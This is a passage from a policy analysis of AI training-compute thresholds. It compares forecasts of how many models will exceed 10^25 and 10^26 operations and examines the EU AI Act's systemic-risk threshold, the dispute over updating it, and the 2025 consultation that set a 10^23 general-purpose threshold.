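The two forecasts are close for 2026 but diverge in 2027. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26 and Epoch AI's is about 30. For the end of 2027, the medians are 47 and about 80, so Epoch AI's count is roughly a year ahead. Kumar and Manning assume that a smaller share of compute goes to training from 2027, which may explain part of the difference.

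Epoch AI warns that its method misses models with relatively little compute. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations. It classed 156 of them as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. It concludes that the true total two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times its projection. The later years of the forecast are also affected, because Epoch AI expects 10^26 to be an average amount of training compute for a notable model by 2030. Its projection of 235 models may therefore be a serious undercount.

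Both groups tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning ran their simulation for 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell inside the 90% interval. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too strong, because they had chosen their input ranges using the same years. Their count for 2024 is a better test, although they had set the size of that year's largest run to the known figure. The simulation gave 23 models above 10^25, and the database had 24.

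Epoch AI tested its forecasting by holding back later data. A forecast based on data up to 2022 was off by an average of five models across four thresholds when predicting the number of new models in 2024, and one based on data up to 2019 was off by 8.5. The test extrapolated training compute directly, without projections of investment or chip prices, so it supports the trend in training compute more than it supports the full set of six inputs.

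### How much the assumptions matter

The growth rate determines how quickly a fixed threshold falls behind. If the largest run grows g-fold a year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

months = 12 × log(10) / log(g)

Suppose a legislator sets a threshold at the compute used in the largest training run to date. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would be ten times the threshold after about 17 months. This would take about 20 months at fourfold growth and 25 months at threefold. After four years, the largest run would be 625 times the threshold at fivefold growth, 256 times at fourfold and 81 times at threefold.

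Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts current growth in training compute for frontier language models at the fast end, at fivefold a year. Epoch AI has put the 90% interval for the trend since 2020 at fourfold to sixfold. It fits that trend to many models, but a rough calculation with only two shows how much the rate depends on the last data point. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and Grok-3 in February 2025 at 4.6 × 10^26, a growth rate of fivefold a year. If the endpoint is instead Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 in July 2025, the rate drops to 3.9-fold.

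Other assumptions can affect the forecast number of models more than growth does. Kumar and Manning rerun the forecast for the end of 2028 in their appendices, changing one input at a time.

| Changed assumption | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Compute grows about 3.7-fold a year | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| Compute grows about 4.9-fold a year | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
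| Largest run's share equally likely anywhere from 5% to 50% | 137 (88–287) | 68 (39–142) |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
| Smaller models get more of the compute (k of 0.5–0.7) | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |

The last row is an attempt to correct for small models missing from the database. Its median of 359 is well above the main forecast's 90% interval of 103 to 306. Kumar and Manning say the interval leaves out this source of error, but a reader who sees only the interval would not know how large the error could be. They also say they don't know how large the correction should be, so 359 is only an illustration.

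The appendices also mistakenly repeat the numbers for a larger training share, cell for cell, as the results for a milder shift towards smaller models, with k between 0.7 and 0.9. The numbers are probably wrong for the milder shift, because they give 46 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, whereas the runs with k above and below that range give 23 and 19. The table above therefore leaves out that run. Readers can see the duplication in the published tables, but correcting it requires running the code.

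Epoch AI's own sensitivity test gave a similar result. Its predicted count of models above 10^26 FLOP depends most consistently on how many notable models developers publish and how compute is spread among them. Using the spread from 2017 instead of 2010 can change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. Investment matters less, and chip efficiency and training time hardly matter.

### What the database shows in late 2026

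In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations had 33 entries. The list covers publicly disclosed models, including Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch describes as still in training. Epoch counts a base model once, however many fine-tuned versions exist. Its staff compiled the list by reviewing releases from companies known to have enough hardware, the top scorers on public tests and the most downloaded large models. Developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly, and in some of those cases Epoch infers it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

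The exact count is uncertain. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, only a judgement that they must be above the threshold. Another 22 are probably below it, but Epoch AI cannot rule them out. Of the models with a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative.

The list is incomplete because its newest models date from about May 2025. A separate Epoch AI table of leading models, as of August 2026, has compute estimates above 10^25 for three later models: Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) and Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25). Together, the two sources include at least 36 models above 10^25, three of them above 10^26.

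Kumar and Manning's intervals for the end of 2026 begin at 51 models above 10^25 and 12 above 10^26. Epoch AI's conservative scenario projects about 10 above 10^26 by then. The recorded counts are lower than all of these, mostly because compute figures have become scarce, so they don't show that the forecasts have failed. The August table has no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5, which were among the strongest models of the first half of 2026.

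The forecasts fit the last period with good coverage fairly well. The database had 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 33 after the releases of May 2025. At that pace, it would have had about 45 by the end of 2025, which is Kumar and Manning's median. But five months is a short period, and Epoch AI has revised its estimates. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited estimates that put two public models above 10^26, while the current list puts only one model released by then, Grok-3, above that level.

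Some of the shortfall above 10^26 may be real. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is barely higher than its estimate for GPT-4.5 and about a seventh of its estimate for Grok-3. If it is right, OpenAI released its leading model in August 2025 without coming near the American threshold. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have used about 3 × 10^27 operations by then. It is unclear from public data whether growth slowed or someone carried out a run that large without publishing the numbers.

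It is just as hard to tell whether an individual model near a threshold is above or below it. The August table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold, with a confidence grade of "Likely". Epoch AI's description of its data defines that grade as accurate to within a factor of ten.

### Rerunning the forecasts

An outsider can rerun much of this work. Epoch AI offers its model data, all updated in November 2026, as free downloads that anyone may reuse with credit. Kumar and Manning print their formula and the range of every input, and promised to put their code on GitHub. A critic could use these to vary the growth rate, the share of compute that goes to training, the size of the largest run or the spread among smaller models, and see which threshold counts change. Epoch AI describes its six inputs in enough detail to rebuild the calculation.

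Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, developers would have to multiply the share of chips they use for AI work by 1.6 every year for AI compute to grow 4.1-fold a year. They could do that for a while, but the share cannot exceed 100%. A critic could reasonably argue for a lower growth rate in the later years of the forecast and show how it changes the result.

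The published reruns are Kumar and Manning's own, in their appendices. The closest thing to an outside check is Epoch AI's forecast. When it came out, Epoch AI knew of no detailed analysis besides Kumar and Manning's. An official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported the project and contributed to it.

The two forecasts are less independent than they look. Both take their historical data from the same database. Kumar and Manning's alternative figures for the training share come from another Epoch AI model, and they thank Josh You, who writes for Epoch AI, for feedback. Their forecast relies mostly on a growth estimate by Dean, who commented on the draft of Epoch AI's forecast. This overlap isn't improper, since few people work on the subject, but it means that agreement between the forecasts is weak evidence that the shared data are right.

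*Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023), a chart published by Our World in Data, also adapts Epoch AI's data. It marks which training compute figures are reported and which are estimated. A regulator who checked the Bureau's count against this chart and the two forecasts would be relying on the same database for all four.

The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks this is mostly because small models take time to collect citations and users, and because developers publish less. It has some evidence for the delay from an older copy of the database, in which the decline began even earlier. Its aggressive scenario assumes that the delay explains the whole decline. If developers are instead producing fewer such models, that scenario's forecast is too high, and there is no second database of similar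 coverage to check this against.

Epoch AI also gives two definitions of a frontier model. Its download page uses the top five models by training compute at the time of release, while its documentation uses the top ten. The difference doesn't affect either forecast, but it would matter if a legislator borrowed the label for a statute. Readers can report errors and missing models by email, and each record in the database includes notes on how staff made the estimate. This makes the database much easier to challenge than the expert judgement behind the Bureau's 10^26. However, readers can't supply a model's compute if its developer keeps that figure secret.

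### Fixed and relative thresholds

Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either expand their capacity to deal with hundreds of models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning also suggest lighter duties for less risky models. A relative threshold would rise automatically as the largest models grew. In the version Kumar and Manning sketch, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months, and the rules would apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

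Kumar and Manning point out that whether it makes sense to set a threshold relative to the largest model depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from being the first to reach abilities that nobody has studied, the models near the frontier are the ones to watch, and older ones can drop out. But if the danger comes from what a model can do, a given ability remains just as dangerous after someone else builds a larger model. If the largest model's compute grows fivefold a year, a model trained 17 months from now with as much compute as today's largest would fall below a threshold of one-tenth of the largest model's compute. Better algorithms would probably make that model more capable than today's largest. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

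In the August table, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (released in April 2026) scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, close to the 150.0 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Its estimated training compute is about a seventh of GPT-5's. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest known model, Grok 4, would be 5 × 10^25. That would cover GPT-5 but miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of five. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also falls just below the EU's fixed threshold.

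A relative threshold also has practical problems. It requires knowing the size of the largest run, but Epoch AI grades its figure for Grok 4 as speculative, meaning it could be off by a factor of 30. A regulator could require developers to report their totals in confidence, but then the companies bound by the threshold couldn't check it. One company's very large run could also release its competitors from their duties. Three months' notice is shorter than the 100 days that Epoch AI takes as the typical length of the largest training runs, so a developer could begin a run under one threshold and finish it under another.

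The case for a fixed number is therefore stronger than it appears from the model counts alone. Developers can plan around it, and it doesn't release a model from oversight just because a bigger one exists. The drawback is a growing caseload, with many of the models well behind the frontier. A regulator could limit the caseload by reviewing the number on a schedule and giving reasons for each change, provided the reviews are frequent enough. The frontier grows tenfold every 17 to 25 months, so a review every three years would be too slow. The AI Act already combines a fixed number with a category that moves with the frontier.

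## The EU threshold of 10^25 operations and the dispute over updating it

The AI Act's test for systemic risk, "high-impact capabilities", compares each model with the most advanced ones, so it gets stricter whenever someone releases a better model. But the threshold of 10^25 operations changes only when the Commission amends it. Since January 2025, governments, companies and experts working for the Commission have pressed for an update, and most of them want a higher threshold.

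### How a model enters the category

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if benchmarks or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

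Training compute is only one of the criteria for designation in Annex XIII. The others are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the number of registered end users, and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so the Commission could designate a fairly small model because many firms depend on it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach, on the grounds that some risks, such as those from biased models, become systemic through wide use.

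Article 52 sets out the procedure.

1. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. If it rejects them, the model counts as one with systemic risk.
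4. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.
5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The provider bears the burden of proof in the second step, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its achieved or expected capabilities. The case should therefore be easier to make for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one at 5 × 10^25. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its decision.

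The timing makes this right harder to use than it looks. The Act's recitals assume that providers will know early that a model will cross the threshold because training "takes considerable planning", as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, concludes that a provider knows this with reasonable certainty once it commits its chips to the main training run. The study gives differing estimates of when that happens. One passage puts it at one to three weeks before training, another at three to four weeks, and a table at between a few days and two weeks. (Heim also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler.)

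On any of these estimates, the provider has to notify before the model exists. It therefore has no test results, which would be the best evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare its planned model with existing ones. They also propose notification in stages, with a fuller submission after training and another when the model is final. Staged notification would help providers too if they could add arguments at each stage.

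The European Commission expects the membership of the systemic-risk category to change. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, describes the category as covering models that are among the most advanced "at that point in time". But the wording of Article 52 offers reassessment only for models the Commission has designated, and doesn't mention those that entered through the compute presumption. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 may be well behind the frontier by 2026, yet its provider has no explicit right to request reassessment. Raising the threshold would release many such models at once, which may be one reason so much of the dispute is about the number.

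### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It names algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as developments that could make this necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes large runs cheaper. The law therefore leaves open both the direction and size of an update.

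Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback. It then sends the adopted act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three, but neither can substitute a different threshold. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

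Parliament and the Council thus have a strong veto but cannot start the process. A government that considers the 10^25 threshold outdated can only press the Commission to act or seek to amend the AI Act itself.

The dispute could also go to court, in theory. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Commission had been required to adopt those criteria by delegated act by December 2013. Article 51 sets no deadline for updating the compute threshold, so anyone bringing a similar case would first have to prove that an update had become necessary, which is what the parties dispute.

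### Where 10^25 came from

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, attributes the change to the arrival of models such as those behind ChatGPT while lawmakers were still working on the law. CERRE criticises the resulting compute thresholds as one-dimensional, in a law that began with technologically neutral rules based on how people use AI.

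Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. In its first questions and answers on the deal, the Commission said that the threshold of 10^25 operations captured the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that it could later be raised or lowered. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about half the compute of the largest training run then known.

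This is a reason to set the threshold near 10^25, and a better one than the US Commerce Department gave when it first proposed its reporting rule, but it does not establish that exact figure. By the same estimate, a threshold of 1.5 × 10^25 would also have covered GPT-4, and the Commission published no calculation favouring either number. The December 2024 version of the questions and answers describes the purpose similarly, as "to capture the most advanced models".

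Erben and colleagues write only that legislators "likely" chose the figure to capture the models that were at the frontier when they drafted the law. The Joint Research Centre ran their project in close collaboration with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If experts working that closely with the AI Office had to infer the reason, other critics probably had no fuller explanation.

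Much of the published technical work came afterwards. According to the editors' note to the collection, the Joint Research Centre began an internal study of the general-purpose chapter with two outside experts after the December 2023 agreement. One clear conclusion was that more scientific work was necessary. The Centre then ran a pool of 15 external experts from September 2024 to June 2025. On 14 October, the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced their six studies, which cover compute, capability, reach and the treatment of modified models.

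Legislators had by then written into Recital 111 of the AI Act that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, don't claim that much for compute. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law without creating duties, so falling short of this standard doesn't invalidate the 10^25 threshold. But critics can judge the threshold against a published standard, which the American documents did not provide.

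### The push for a higher threshold

In a document dated 20 January 2025, the French government became the first to ask the Commission to update the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for systemic risk. It asked for the update by 2 August 2025, when the duties for providers would begin to apply. The news service MLex obtained the document, and Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported the request in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. The request was part of France's contribution to a package for simplifying EU law, and their report mentions no alternative figure.

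By July, France and Germany were both pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Easing that burden is a weak legal argument for the change, because Article 51 ties an amendment to the state of the art and doesn't mention the cost to providers.

An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than legislators had intended, but included no calculation for the tenfold increase. It also asked for an optional capability-based test, so that a provider could rely on what its model can do instead of how much compute went into it.

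A more influential intervention came on 10 July 2025 from the independent experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the text, names nine of them, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and Markus Anderljung, who had written about risk thresholds with Koessler. Their statement appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They thought 10^25 might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but expected it soon to catch far more than the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to use several tools:

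- an update of the threshold
- a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption
- thresholds based on something other than compute, such as capability
- enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

The statement doesn't explicitly call for a higher threshold or propose a new figure. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised it as a call for an increase, which is a fair inference because the experts complained that the law would cover too many models. The experts also asked for a way to contest the presumption. Article 52 already has a rebuttal procedure, but they wanted one that providers could rely on to work quickly.

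Their fourth tool is for the Commission to announce enforcement priorities, which could ease the burden on providers of older models without changing the threshold. This wouldn't need a delegated act, so Parliament and the Council couldn't veto it.

Erben and colleagues, who made the fullest argument for a particular figure, recommend a threshold of 10^26 operations. They argue that 10^25 would cover too many models, including previous-generation ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators have limited capacity to evaluate them. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This target is stricter than it sounds beside the Code drafters' figure of 5 to 15, which counts providers, because one provider can have several models above the threshold.

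The recommendation is also tentative. In the same summary, Erben and colleagues write that there is no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broader range of models. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Across three dates up to August 2026, their projections for the number of models above 10^25 run from 25 to 2,007, a range too wide to show how much capacity a regulator would need.

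They see the change to 10^26 as the first in a series. The executive summary proposes reviews twice a year, while the main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Such a body could respond sooner to a breakthrough, but companies would be less certain about future thresholds. To reduce that uncertainty, regulators could publish non-binding ranges for them. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for roughly a doubling between reviews. Parliament and the Council can take three to six months to scrutinise a delegated act, so with twice-yearly changes, one act would barely be in force before the Commission had to prepare the next.

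Erben and colleagues also warn that any of these systems could encourage laboratories to disclose information strategically. If the threshold followed the largest known training run, for example, a leading laboratory could affect its competitors' duties by choosing when to reveal how much compute it had used.

### What the Commission did with the requests

Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission would tell member states about its plan for the threshold at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. National representatives coordinate the Act's application through the Board. The Commission could change the threshold on its own by delegated act, and preferred to keep the question out of its broader reform of EU digital law.

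In a position paper on the reform, which the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to 23 October 2025, the German government asked for new criteria for high-impact capabilities. Heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* describes these criteria as going beyond computing power. This differs from asking for a higher threshold, because a capability criterion could exempt an inefficient model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and cover a very efficient one trained with 5 × 10^24.

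The Commission's internal plans appear to have separated the two requests, putting a review of the compute threshold first and leaving until later the systemic-risk criteria that could make the threshold matter less. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises a note from early February, seen by MLex, that lists the threshold review among the year's priorities and the criteria among the "de-prioritised" items. It was uncertain whether the criteria would wait beyond 2026.

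Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of 9 April, the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 operations in the following months, just before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

Because of the delay, a company planning a training run in early 2026 had to prepare for duties that might no longer apply by the time it released its model.

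### Reasons not to raise it

Much of the dispute comes down to whether the threshold should follow the frontier or a fixed level of ability. To stay at about half of the largest known run, as in 2023, it would have had to rise by spring 2026, when that run was Grok 4's, to

10^25 × (5 × 10^26) / (2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 2.4 × 10^26

To stay at the same level of ability, it would have to fall. Even at 1.8-fold a year, the slowest rate of algorithmic progress among the estimates that Epoch AI cites, three years would bring it down to

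10^25 / 1.8^3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24

The two answers differ by a factor of about 140, and more data on training runs would not reconcile them. Erben and colleagues recognise the conflict and list algorithmic efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold. They choose the frontier reading partly because a lower threshold would cover many old models, and also because the frontier reading better fits the Act's definition of the category.

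The practical case against raising the threshold is stronger. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have removed the presumption from one of the most capable models of August 2025. Because many developers keep their compute secret, outsiders also cannot confirm that the proposed figure would cover the intended 10 to 20 models.

Supporters of an increase reply that the Commission can designate any model the threshold misses. Erben and colleagues make this point and conclude that the threshold need not be perfect. But designation puts the burden on the Commission, which has to notice the model, gather evidence and justify a decision under Annex XIII. When a model is above the threshold, its provider has to notify the Commission and prove that the model is an exception. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would move that burden to the Commission for every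 model between the two figures, unless its provider admitted that the model had high-impact capabilities.

The AI Office is short of staff. The experts behind the Code wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier developments. Supporters of a higher threshold cite limited capacity as a reason to reduce the caseload, but a regulator that struggles to follow the frontier will also struggle to find dangerous models that nobody has reported.

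However, including too many models burdens their providers, who must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are much heavier than the reports that the US rule would have required, so a crude proxy is harder to defend in the EU.

A better way for older models to lose their classification would address much of the complaint without exempting new ones. The Commission could decide rebuttals within a fixed time and extend reassessment to models classified through the presumption. Each rebuttal would take staff time, but the provider would have to supply the evidence. If most of the models above 10^25 proved unremarkable, the Commission would have a documented reason to raise the threshold.

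### Who can speak at each stage

The Act gives different groups a say over a single model and over the threshold itself.

| Group | On one model's classification | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Can rebut the presumption for their own model, or seek reassessment after a designation | Can lobby and comment on a draft |
| National governments | Learn of panel alerts through the AI Board | Send experts to the consultation; can block an amendment in the Council |
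| European Parliament | No formal role | Can block an amendment |
| Scientific panel | Can send the AI Office an alert | Can advise, but cannot start an amendment |
| Advisory forum | No formal role | Can give an opinion if the Board or Commission asks |
| Public | No formal role | Can normally comment on a draft |

The provider's rebuttal is the only outside challenge in the table that the Commission must accept or reject on its merits, but it does not change the threshold.

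The scientific panel has the power most useful to an outsider with technical evidence. It can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give facts and reasons, and the European Commission informs the AI Board before using its powers to investigate. The Act allows the Commission to act on an alert but does not require it to. The Commission also asks the panel to advise on classification and evaluation methods, and lists compute measurement among its members' fields. Panel members could therefore recommend a different threshold, but Parliament and the Council could not vote on a change until the Commission drafted an act.

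The advisory forum is larger and can do less on its own initiative. Its 174 members come from companies, universities and civil society, and the European Commission chose them from more than 700 applicants. The EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies and three European standards bodies have permanent seats. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and provide opinions when the AI Board or the Commission requests them. A member who thinks 10^25 is too high or too low can say so in a meeting but has no right to an official answer. Recital 111 encourages the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society about thresholds, but lets the Office decide how and when.

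People outside these bodies depend heavily on what others disclose. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk category, but it can keep a provider's arguments for an exemption confidential because it has a duty to protect trade secrets. The public can formally comment on the threshold only once the Commission has a draft amendment, while governments and companies can make their case in private before then. The French request of January 2025 and the priorities note of February 2026 both became known through MLex, which is mostly available only by subscription.

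## The EU consultation of 2025 on what counts as a general-purpose model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin well below 10^25 operations, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Providers of any general-purpose model have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. But the Act defines such a model only in words, as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify, but it doesn't specify how much data counts as large.

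The Commission wanted a numerical threshold that companies could check for themselves before the duties began on 2 August 2025. It could set this threshold through guidelines, which Parliament and the Council cannot veto. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The proposal of April 2025

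In *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, published on 22 April 2025, the European Commission invited companies, researchers, civil society groups and public authorities to answer a survey by 22 May. The survey was about a 20-page working document, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The law firm Bird & Bird points out in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that there was no draft of the guidelines, only a "Preliminary Approach".

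The AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and had been trained with more than 10^22 operations. It would presume that a model trained with fewer operations was not general-purpose. Evidence could rebut either presumption, so a model that only transcribed speech could fall outside the rules even if it had been trained with 10^23 operations.

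The Office called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but "currently the best metric for legal certainty". It considered benchmarks too immature for this purpose and wanted a test that small firms could apply easily. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one figure, which suited the wording of Recital 98.

The 10^22 figure came from four unnamed models, three with about a billion parameters and one with 3.8 billion. Their training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a factor of 40, so the claim that such models "typically" took about 10^22 was loose. The Office published the inputs for each model, which the US Commerce Department did not do for the 10^26 figure.

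The consultation also proposed that a firm modifying someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, would become the provider of the modified model if the modification used more compute than a third of the relevant threshold. That meant about 3 × 10^21 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk.

FIZ Karlsruhe, a German non-profit institute for scientific information, reprinted 21 of the survey questions in its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025). In the first, the AI Office called a pragmatic metric "highly desirable" and asked whether respondents agreed that compute was the best one "despite its various shortcomings", which encourages them to say yes. Other questions were more open. The AI Office asked whether 10^22 was a reasonable threshold, which modifications its thresholds would misclassify, and how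 a company could estimate the compute used to produce synthetic data it had obtained from someone else. It also asked how many models and firms the threshold would cover, which its own document did not forecast.

### Objections to compute as the test

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks, accepted the threshold of 10^22 FLOP for the time being. But in its *Consultation Response* (2025), it answered no to the consultation's first question because it doubted that compute alone would remain a reliable guide as hardware and software developed. It suggested also considering the range of tasks a model can perform and the kinds of input it accepts.

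AFME's more practical objection was about access to information. Banks mostly use models that other companies have trained, and compute is "not always a metric that model providers are willing to disclose", so a bank might be unable to work out its own legal position. AFME also wanted regulators to treat fine-tuning for narrow tasks as ordinary use of a model. Despite its objection, it answered yes when the AI Office asked whether compute was the best metric for modifications.

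The software trade association BSA (2025) argued that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and might misidentify the companies the law covers. The AI Office had chosen compute for the opposite reason, to provide legal certainty. A threshold provides it mainly to developers that know their own training compute. It gives less certainty to companies building on a model whose compute is secret, or to anyone planning around a figure that the Office expects to change.

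FIZ Karlsruhe rejected compute as a sole criterion, calling it "hard to determine while being imprecise". It gave a weak example of a capable model below the threshold, OpenAI's o4-mini, which it had heard had about 8 billion parameters. It calculated that such a model would need at least 400 billion training tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. The correct figure is about 200 billion, and either is small for a modern model. The language models for which the Commission later published token counts all had fewer parameters, yet they were trained on between 3 trillion and 36 trillion tokens.

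FIZ Karlsruhe's other arguments were better. It pointed out that developers often publish the number of parameters but not the number of tokens, and that distillation can make a small model much stronger than its own training compute suggests. It would have preferred providers to assess the risks of a model's possible uses to determine whether the rules applied, much as companies do under data protection law. Its second suggestion was to use a set of benchmarks that the industry already uses. Companies advertise their scores on these tests, so a company that held its model back to avoid regulation would make it look worse than its competitors' models. This partly answers Heim and Koessler's worry about deliberate underperformance, though the incentive is weaker for a company that competes on price.

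FIZ Karlsruhe wanted two thresholds if the Commission insisted on using compute. Models below the lower one would never count as general-purpose, and those above the higher one always would. For models in between, regulators would weigh other criteria, such as those in Annex XIII. But companies in the middle band would lose the simple test the AI Office wanted to give them.

Neither AFME nor FIZ Karlsruhe gave an estimate when asked how many models the threshold would cover. FIZ Karlsruhe thought no reliable estimate was possible because openly available models are easy to adapt and a single entry on a model-sharing site can represent many variants.

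### From 10^22 to 10^23

The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties began. They keep compute as the main test but change most of the numbers.

| | April proposal | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a general-purpose model | 10^22 operations | 10^23 operations |
| What the model must generate | Text or images | Language (as text or audio), or images or video from text |
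| Another firm becomes the provider if its modification uses more than | A third of the legal threshold | A third of the original model's training compute |
| Large modification by the original provider | Can create a new model | Remains the same model |
| Permitted inaccuracy in compute figures | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | 30% of the reported estimate |

The European Commission explained the higher threshold in a footnote. It considered several of the models behind the April figure unrepresentative of what the Act should cover, because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them only for research. It removed two of the four models and added six others, all above 10^23.

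This is a sensible reason for changing the sample, but it doesn't explain everything in the new one. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is still included, at 7.5 × 10^22 operations, so one of the Commission's reference models falls below the threshold that the sample is meant to support. The estimate for an image generator in both lists fell from 1.2 × 10^23 to roughly 10^23 only because the Commission now assumed that its chips had run at 50% of peak speed instead of 56%.

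The new figure also gives "a large amount of data" a much stricter meaning. By the usual formula, a model with exactly one billion parameters reaches the threshold when

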